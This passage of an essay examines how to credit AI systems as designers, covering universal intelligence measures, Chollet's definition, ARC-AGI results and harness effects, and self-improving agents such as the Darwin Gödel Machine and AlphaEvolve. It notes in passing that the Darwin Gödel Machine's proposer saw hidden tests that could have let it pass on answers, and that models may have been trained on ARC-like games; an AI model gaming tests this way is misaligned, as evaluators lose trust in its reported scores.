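2. If the Turing test is legitimate science, then looking for such signs can be legitimate science.
3. A machine passes the test when people repeatedly mistake its products for those of a mind. People have repeatedly taken nature for the product of a mind, so nature passes, and its cause is probably intelligent.

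He presents this as a challenge to the Turing test. Anyone who finds the third conclusion absurd, he argues, should stop trusting the test.

But the third conclusion leaves out most of what the judge does. The judge can ask questions that the machine's programmers did not foresee and compare the answers with those of a real person. People who see design in a butterfly have never compared it with one that somebody actually designed. Montañez replies that organisms also cope with new challenges and that scientists question nature through experiments. He concedes, though, that if questioning is essential and irreplaceable, the two methods are only similar.

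He argues more convincingly that knowing exactly how a system works does not show that it lacks intelligence. If it did, no computer could ever count as intelligent, because engineers understand computers down to the transistor. So an evaluator cannot conclude that a designer is unintelligent just because it is a language model in a search loop.

The mathematician William Dembski proposed a formal procedure in his book *The Design Inference* (1998). An investigator considers regularity first, then chance, and should accept design if the event is not of a kind that regularly happens, is very improbable by chance, and fits a suitable pattern. One of his main examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who had to decide at random which party to list first on the ballot. He listed the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. Fair draws would put them first at least that often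 in about one of every 52 billion such series.

Fitelson and colleagues agree that the record counts against Caputo, but for a different reason. A cheat would list his own party first nearly every time, so the record is probable if Caputo cheated and very improbable if the draws were fair. Under Dembski's procedure, the investigator never considers what the design hypothesis predicts, and must reject every possible explanation by regularity or chance, including those that nobody has thought of.

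In a reply on the website Metanexus, Dembski defends elimination as an extension of the statistician Ronald Fisher's method, which treats certain results as grounds for rejecting a chance hypothesis. But rejecting one hypothesis does not establish a particular alternative. The traveller who rejects "random shapes" as an explanation of the gears still has to consider natural selection.

An evaluator needs some assumptions about the designer to work out what a design hypothesis predicts. Sober limits which assumptions are allowed, and argues on that basis that the biological design argument is defective. Boudry and Leuridan (2011) reply in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* that his limits would also forbid sound everyday reasoning, and that the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence. Yudkowsky's assumption that goals are orderly is modest by comparison, but it predicts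 very little about how a designer works.

### Telling foresight from trial and error

The information-theoretic limit on Turing's judge also applies to evaluators of designers. If a designer could equally well have produced a program by foresight or by trial and error, studying the program will not show which it used, so the evaluator needs evidence about how the designer works.

A record of the attempts is the most direct evidence. If the designer found the 30-bit program after 16 random attempts instead of 4,096, blind trial explains only about 4 bits, and the other 26 need another source. But the record may omit some attempts. For example, a record of a game played by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue shows only the moves played, although the computer examined hundreds of millions of moves per second before choosing each one.

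A designer's success in few attempts also does not show how it acquired its knowledge. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow outer process, such as natural selection, uses many trials to shape a fast inner process that learns from few. A language model that writes a good program at the first attempt may likewise depend on a vast number of adjustments made during training. This does not make the model unintelligent, since human brains are also the product of a long history of selection.

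The evaluator can also look for parts the designer has reused. Natural selection mostly modifies what a lineage already has, so the planthopper's gears were not available to the beetle, whereas an engineer who understands gears can put them in a clock, a mill or a bicycle. Wolfram thinks that people recognise artefacts largely because engineers have kept reusing the same basic shapes. An exact copy proves little, because a search procedure can move pieces of code between programs without foresight. The same idea appearing in programs for unrelated jobs, adapted to each, is better evidence.

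The evaluator can learn even more by changing the goal. Yudkowsky notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The alien "bees" would presumably keep making nearly identical machines. Suppose the evaluator asks the designer of the 30-bit program for a program that does a different but equally difficult job. A designer that relies on random trial will need about as many attempts as before, but one that has learned something that applies to both jobs should need fewer. The evaluator can then score the designer on its success at new tasks. The traveller cannot do this with the alien machine, and would have to find its makers and ask them to build something else.

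## Scoring a system by the skills it can produce

An evaluator who can set new tasks for a designer has to decide which tasks to set and how much weight to give each. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed counting every task a computer can pose. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula.

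An environment here is anything that exchanges signals with an agent. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A game of chess fits this description. So does a request for a payroll program, where the designer acts by handing over code and the reward is the code's score on a test. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

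- π is the agent.
- E is the set of environments. It includes any environment that a computer can simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine". The reference machine plays the part of a programming language.
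- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An intelligence test that marks 10 as correct therefore partly tests whether people prefer simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

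The formula sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A much cruder agent beats it by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and choosing that action nine times out of ten. Neural architecture search would score badly for the same reason as Deep Blue. However, Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high either, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. People are the clearest examples of intelligence available, so a low human score would give an evaluator reason to doubt the scale.

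### The reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two. The evaluator then switches to a reference machine on which the first environment takes 3 bits and the third takes 1.

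| Reference machine | Weights of the three environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Replacement | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Neither agent has changed, but B is now ahead.

A theorem shows that changing the machine adds at most the length of a translation program to each complexity K, because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other. But a shift of two bits was enough to reverse the order here, and real translation programs are much longer. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machines are simple.

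*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine but scores close to zero on some other machine. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it gets nearly the highest possible score.

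One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. AIXI's usual first action brings no reward from then on, and any other first action brings full reward forever. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight by adding about ten bits to the description of every other environment. An agent's score then depends almost entirely on its first action.

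Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective", although they also call their own machines unnatural. Evaluators could require a machine that translates easily into one they already trust, but they would then have to justify that trust. A more modest precaution is to describe the environments in several ordinary programming languages and distrust any ranking that changes with the language.

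### From the formula to a test

Nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure has the same weakness.

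For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environment programs at random and scoring the agent on a sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes up the problem of building such a test. Sampling keeps another fault of the formula, that very short environments dominate the score. If the list in the example continued with one environment at each length, the first seven would hold more than 99 percent of the weight. The real list is less regular, but Legg and Hutter say that short programs contribute by far the most, so a designer that could write an operating system would score barely higher for it.

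*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives complex environments more influence and proposes a test that adjusts its difficulty to the agent and gives a usable score whenever the evaluator stops it. To avoid the problem with K, it draws on a measure called Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Because slow programs count as complex, a search for the simplest one can eventually end. An earlier test of this type asked people to continue letter series of known complexity, such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with "g" because two series alternate. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers later found that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which cast doubt on letter series too.

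An agent's universal intelligence score also does not depend on where its ability comes from. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table, if later rewards count for little. Such a table would be impossibly large in practice, because with ten possible signals from the environment on each turn, 20 turns would need about 10²⁰ entries. But a designer with a large library of finished programs is realistic and could score as high as one that works out each program from a few examples.

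### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, bases his definition on this difference. He argues that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or practice to reach any level of performance on a task without making a system more intelligent. He therefore separates the system that learns from what it produces. An intelligent system generates a *skill program*, which then performs one task. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games would be an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game would be a skill program.

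The procedure fits designers directly:

1. The designer writes a program for the task.
2. The program responds to a training example, and the designer receives feedback.
3. The designer revises the program and tries it on the next example, until training ends.
4. The final program faces new examples without any help from the designer.

Skill belongs to the program. Intelligence belongs to the designer, and Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which the designer turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require generalisation. In symbols:

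I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over every course of training C that leads to a good enough program, and p(C) is the probability of that course. θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. The remaining three terms measure information. They are easier to follow with an example in which the shortest good enough program for a task is 1,000 bits long:

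- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the designer's initial state already supplies. If someone who had the untrained designer would still need 800 bits to write the program, P is 0.2.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the training examples offer, added up over all the steps. If they offer 300 bits in total, E is 0.3.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained designer and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If 600 bits are missing, GD is 0.6.

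The last term reflects a disagreement with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Chollet imagines a program that has to learn labels for points on a line. It sees "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15, and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest program for past examples may discard information that would be useful later, so a designer that always picks it will do well only on tasks without real novelty.

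### Equal products from 20 and 10,000 examples

Suppose two designers produce programs with the same score on a held-out task, one after seeing 20 examples and the other after seeing 10,000. Chollet's experience term measures only information that is relevant and new to the learner, not the number of examples. If the second designer learned everything from its first 20 examples, the rest add nothing to this term, but if it learned a little from each example, all 10,000 count.

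With invented values, and with ω and θ set to 1, the comparison might look like this:

| Designer | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed 20 examples, knew little beforehand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Needed 10,000 examples, knew little beforehand | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Needed 20 examples, knew most of the answer beforehand | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The fast learner in the first row scores only six times as high as the slow one, although it needs 500 times fewer examples. The gap might be wider in practice, because a program that fits 10,000 examples usually has less left to get right, which would lower the slow designer's GD. The third row matters more for judging language models, because it shows that a designer that had already seen similar programs in training could succeed after 20 examples and still score below the slow learner.

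Chollet's terms are defined using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either, and they also depend on a reference machine. He does not claim to have found the only correct definition. For practical comparisons, he advises evaluators to choose systems with similar prior knowledge, set a level of skill that all of them can reach, and see which needs the least experience to reach it. He also thinks the tasks should matter to people, because the range of human tasks is the only one that anyone can yet assess meaningfully. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid that dependence on people. Chollet's evaluator still makes a subjective choice, but states it openly in ω, so others can dispute it.

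The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. An evaluator can therefore treat efficient learning as evidence of a designer's intelligence without having a complete theory of intelligence.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet designed ARC to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. They use no words or learned symbols. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and a set of 200 puzzles was kept private so that neither developers nor their systems could see them.

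Progress on the original puzzles led to the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and the winner scored 24 percent. Commercial systems, which did not face the contest's strict limits on computing, did better. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 a task, and Poetiq's solver reached 54 percent. The best entries proposed a solution, checked it against feedback and revised it, which is close to Chollet's picture of a designer writing skill programs.

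Both tests now have little room left to measure improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the original test and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the count of actions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released a test made of small games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan a way to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

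The score depends on how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 percent for that level. The score cannot exceed 100 percent, so a system gains nothing by taking fewer actions than the person. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

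Counting actions is a rough way to measure Chollet's experience term, since each action gives the player new information about the game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. But counting actions doesn't measure P, Chollet's term for prior knowledge, because nobody measures what a model already knew about games of this kind.

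Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, records 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last result puzzled him because OpenAI said Sol had carried out the final stage of another model's training by itself. A system could apparently be a capable designer and still play simple games badly. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent later in 2026.

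### One model, two scores

Some of Sol's difficulty came from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new score at 38.3 percent, so the earlier 7.8 percent was a lower bound on what Sol could score.

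Chollet responded that harnesses containing knowledge of the test are unacceptable, but that developers may use general settings available to any customer if they report them along with the cost. An earlier experiment with Duke University had shown why test-specific harnesses are misleading. With a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game that the harness suited and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

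ARC Prize therefore tested Astra with the two harnesses introduced earlier. The Standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results on non-public games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

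| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed the level. The median is an easier standard than the one reported at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people even after they could win, and now accepts that this was wrong.

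But the result depends on measuring efficiency by the number of actions. Chollet notes that evaluators could also use computation, time or energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a 90-minute session of roughly nine games would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity, so a comparison by energy would almost certainly put people far ahead.

### What ARC Prize and its critics conclude

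ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It is considering how later tests could cover open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves.

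The sharpest criticism is in the title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. Strands Agents, which is promoting its own harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with it. Nobody has verified that figure, and the company may have used different games.

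TNW is right about the comparison, but its title is overstated. ARC Prize describes the adapter as giving the model a better memory but no knowledge of the games. The people in the baseline could remember their earlier moves too, and Sol had similar help when it scored 38.3 percent. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a gap of about 60 points is hard to explain by the harness alone.

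The models' prior knowledge is a more serious problem. Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so its developers could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Its output described the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before it had made a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. An evaluator would expect these results if part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from a larger P, though they do not show what Anthropic trained the model on. Astra also appeared after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to its score.

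### Scoring the designer of a solver

In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the game. Astra was fully a designer here, but the score covers the model and its tools together.

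The 2024 experiment by Hu and colleagues is harder to fit to Chollet's definition because GPT-4 designed a solver, and a solver that works out the rule of each new puzzle is itself an intelligent system in Chollet's sense. To score GPT-4 as a designer, an evaluator would have to treat "build a solver for this family of puzzles" as a single task, repeat it with many unfamiliar families, and measure how much feedback GPT-4 needed for each.

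By that count, the designer had little experience, since it received one new score in each of its 25 rounds. Its priors were far larger, and included everything GPT-4 had learned in training and the code and human designs it started with. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to the final design.

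## Separating the designer's contribution from search, tools and people

GPT-4, the search loop, the scoring and the researchers' starting code together produced the ARC solvers of 2024. To judge how good a designer GPT-4 was, an evaluator has to separate its contribution from the others.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, studied an early version of this problem in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers, the broader question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The editor concludes that the machine's "true Designer" is the person together with the environment that supplied the information.

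### Ashby's selection amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) set aside the "real" nature of intelligence and argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. A child doodling with 50 symbols could write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident, although there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than 100,000 times a second. The child and the air produce false equations just as readily, but a child who learns mathematics stops writing them.

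Even if selection is the hard part, Ashby thought a machine could do more than its designer. A critic might object that the machine can select only what it was built to select, but Ashby compared this objection to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could amplify a man's power. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

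Selection can likewise work in two stages. Ashby imagines choosing the plumber Green over Brown, the only other plumber he knows, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then also selects Green, by finding his number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby's Homeostat put this into practice. It consisted of four electrical units that acted on each other, each with a needle. If the needles did not settle in the centre, the machine tried new internal settings until they did. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which would succeed. He suggested that a noisy vacuum tube could supply endless variation instead. Such a machine can find a solution that its maker could not have found, because the maker only has to specify what counts as a solution.

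Someone still has to write the specification. Ashby's example of a goal for a future machine was a stable society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would accept any society that met these conditions, including a police state. If the society it chose turned out to be a good place to live, much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote conditions that ruled out bad societies, or to luck.

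The secretary's selection also depends on the directory. Without one, the secretary would have to dial numbers at random and ask for Green, which would take about 25,000 calls on average. The people who compiled the directory did most of the work of connecting the name to the number. A machine can exceed its maker, but an evaluator should ask where the additional information came from.

Ashby recognised that random search alone could take far too long. The search becomes manageable if the machine can test each part of a solution separately, as in the earlier example of 30 yes-or-no choices. A person who finds a way to divide the problem therefore makes a large contribution, even if the machine does all the testing.

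### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

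1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

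After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software projects, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. Part of this difference probably arose because choosing the best of many agents on a small sample favours lucky ones.

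Zhang and colleagues also ran *ablations*, which are runs with one part removed or simplified:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row removes self-improvement, because the agent that makes the changes never improves. The SWE-bench score still rose from 20 to 39 percent, so 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on agents becoming better at modifying agents. Self-improvement may account for the other 11. This explanation is supported by the share of agents that could still edit code, which was 51 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent in this ablation. However, the full run cost about $22,000 and the ablated one about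 $10,000, so some of the difference may come from extra computation.

Removing the archive did the most damage, because one bad change then held back everything that followed. In the full run, the lineage that led to the best agent twice produced an agent that scored lower than its parent, then improved again. People wrote the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and the agents could not change them, so the most important part in these ablations was a human contribution.

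The discovered agents also use search themselves. One improvement was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The final score therefore reflects these repeated attempts as well as the trials that produced the agents.

Zhang and colleagues describe the process as fully autonomous, which is true of the 80 rounds but not of the preparation. People kept the models' weights fixed and wrote o1's instructions, which included advice on what makes a good tool. The instructions also included the hidden tests for the failed task. This could have let o1 pass on answers, but the researchers saw no sign of it when they inspected the logs and the changes.

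Some later systems leave fewer decisions to people. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure that modifies it and has achieved gains in more than one domain, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search evaluates agents by using a measure based on each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This addresses the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent with a high coding score will also be good at improving agents.

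### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes code that scores each version. The system shows earlier programs and their scores to two of Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which propose edits. It then runs the edited programs and stores the promising ones for later prompts. The smaller model produces many proposals quickly, and the larger one occasionally produces better ones.

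AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard search program and developed one that found the new method, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

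The ablations covered matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One ablation gave the models the same starting program every time instead of earlier results. Others removed the background information from the prompt, used only a small model, or let AlphaEvolve change only one function. Every change made the results worse. Novikov and colleagues conclude that each component significantly improves the results, but the runs do not measure how much each would contribute without the others.

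Models seem to contribute more to AlphaEvolve's results than they did to those of FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions, so blind trial could explain about ten fewer bits of its results. It also benefits from larger models, which FunSearch did not.

People also contributed a great deal. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to present them. For some matrix sizes, the results improved when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring methods that led to valid solutions. The scoring code alone can contain much of what an expert knows about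 a problem.

### Whether simpler searches do as well

An ablation can show that a system needs some kind of search, but not that it needs its own elaborate method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other produces programs in batches and shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In every setting, at least one of them matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system with the same budget.

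This seems to conflict with AlphaEvolve's ablation, in which removing earlier results made the system worse. But the batch method also uses earlier programs, so earlier results could help even if complicated rules for selecting them add little. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that the simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and a rival, ShinkaEvolve, in any domain, and do worse in the three domains it examines. Both claims could be true, since matching one system is easier than beating two. *Hill Sampling* also proposes its own simple method, which it describes as competitive, so it is not a defence of elaborate search.

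The set of programs the search could explore made more difference than the search method. When *Simple Baselines* changed this set, both simple and complex methods found better mathematical results. An evaluator who compared only the search methods would miss this, because people had usually chosen the set before the search began.

A comparison can also understate what search contributes if the simpler method draws on the search's own results. *EvoFlux* (2026) presents a system that evolves sequences of tool calls for small models. With one model, its search scored 3.94, while the best of 18 random picks from the search's own candidates scored 3.91. The small gap does not show that evolution adds little, because evolution had produced those candidates. *EvoFlux* acknowledges that a fair comparison with repeated sampling would generate all 18 from scratch.

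Another check is to replace the language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and reports good results for the cost with open-weight models. Getting results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on those five problems therefore does not require Google's system. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published results, so it does not show which system would do better on the same budget.

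### Dividing the credit

Even perfect ablations may not give each part a share of the credit. Suppose a coding system solves 20 percent of its tasks. Its owners can add a search over many drafts, switch to a better model, or do both:

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 20 | 30 |
| With search | 35 | 60 |

Search alone adds 15 points and the better model alone adds 10, but together they add 40. The 15 points beyond their sum of 25 come from the interaction between them. The old model might keep repeating one mistake, so extra drafts help little, while the better model might learn from each failed draft.

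Removing one component at a time from the complete system gives different figures. Removing search lowers the score by 30 points, and going back to the old model lowers it by 25. These losses total 55 points, more than the full gain of 40, because both include the whole interaction, so it is counted twice. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a similar pattern on SWE-bench. Removing self-improvement lowered its score by 11 points and removing the archive lowered it by 27, a total of 38, although the full system had gained 30.

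The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids counting the interaction twice by averaging over the order in which the parts arrive:

- Search adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 22.5.
- The better model adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 17.5.

The shares add up to 40 because the rule gives each part half of the interaction. This even split is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that 7.5 of the 15 interaction points belong to search, since all 15 disappear if either part is missing. An evaluator can usually avoid dividing them by asking a more specific question, such as how adding or removing search would change the score. Adding search to the old model should raise the score by 15 points, while removing it from the complete system should lower the score by 30.

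Zhang and colleagues provide a real example. They ran the starting agent and the best SWE-bench agent with models other than the one used in the search:

| Model | Starting code | Code after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model scores slightly lower than the older one with the starting code, but 9.5 points higher with the improved code. The gain from the improved code also varies by model, from 10 points with o3-mini to 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the improved code raised that model's score by 16.5 points but the two Claude models' scores by only a little over one point. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results suggest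 that most of the improvement there was specific to o3-mini.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, following o1's suggestions, and the archive preserved the versions that led to it. Crediting the code with 30 points does not show how much the two models and the archive each contributed. Testing every combination of four parts, such as the model, search, archive and instructions, would require 16 versions of the system. At $10,000 a run, testing each version once would cost $160,000, and repeating runs to check for luck would cost more.

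### Choosing the boundary

The evaluator can draw the boundary of the designer in several places, and each choice requires a different report:

| What counts as the designer | What to compare | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Different models with the same harness, budget and scoring | Results with at least two harnesses, in case the ranking changes |
| The model, harness and search | The full system and simple repeated sampling with the same model | Score, number of attempts and total cost, including failed runs |
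| All of these and the scoring code | Results on the system's own score and on held-out tasks | The gap between the two, and any feedback the system received from hidden tests |
| All of these and the people who set it up | Results from different people using the same system | Their starting code, instructions, time spent and abandoned attempts |

A wider boundary can be appropriate. A company that wants a faster algorithm may care only whether AlphaEvolve and its engineers can produce one together. But a score for everything inside a wide boundary cannot support a claim about one part of it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were achieved with different harnesses, so they are scores for two different systems, even though the model was the same.

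Ashby's "true Designer" included the environment, which raises the question of whether the test scores a designer receives should count as part of the designer. A designer deserves credit for using feedback well, even though the information came from outside. This skill can be measured by giving several designers the same feedback and comparing their next attempts. Another test is to replace the true scores with random ones, since a designer that does just as well with random scores was not using the feedback.

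For a system that modifies itself, the evaluator also has to choose which version to judge. The best agent from a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a product of that run, and its 50 percent score on SWE-bench measures how well it fixes software. To judge it as a designer, the evaluator could start two new runs with the same code and budget, with this agent making every change in one and the original agent making every change in the other. If the new agent is the better designer, its run should produce better agents.

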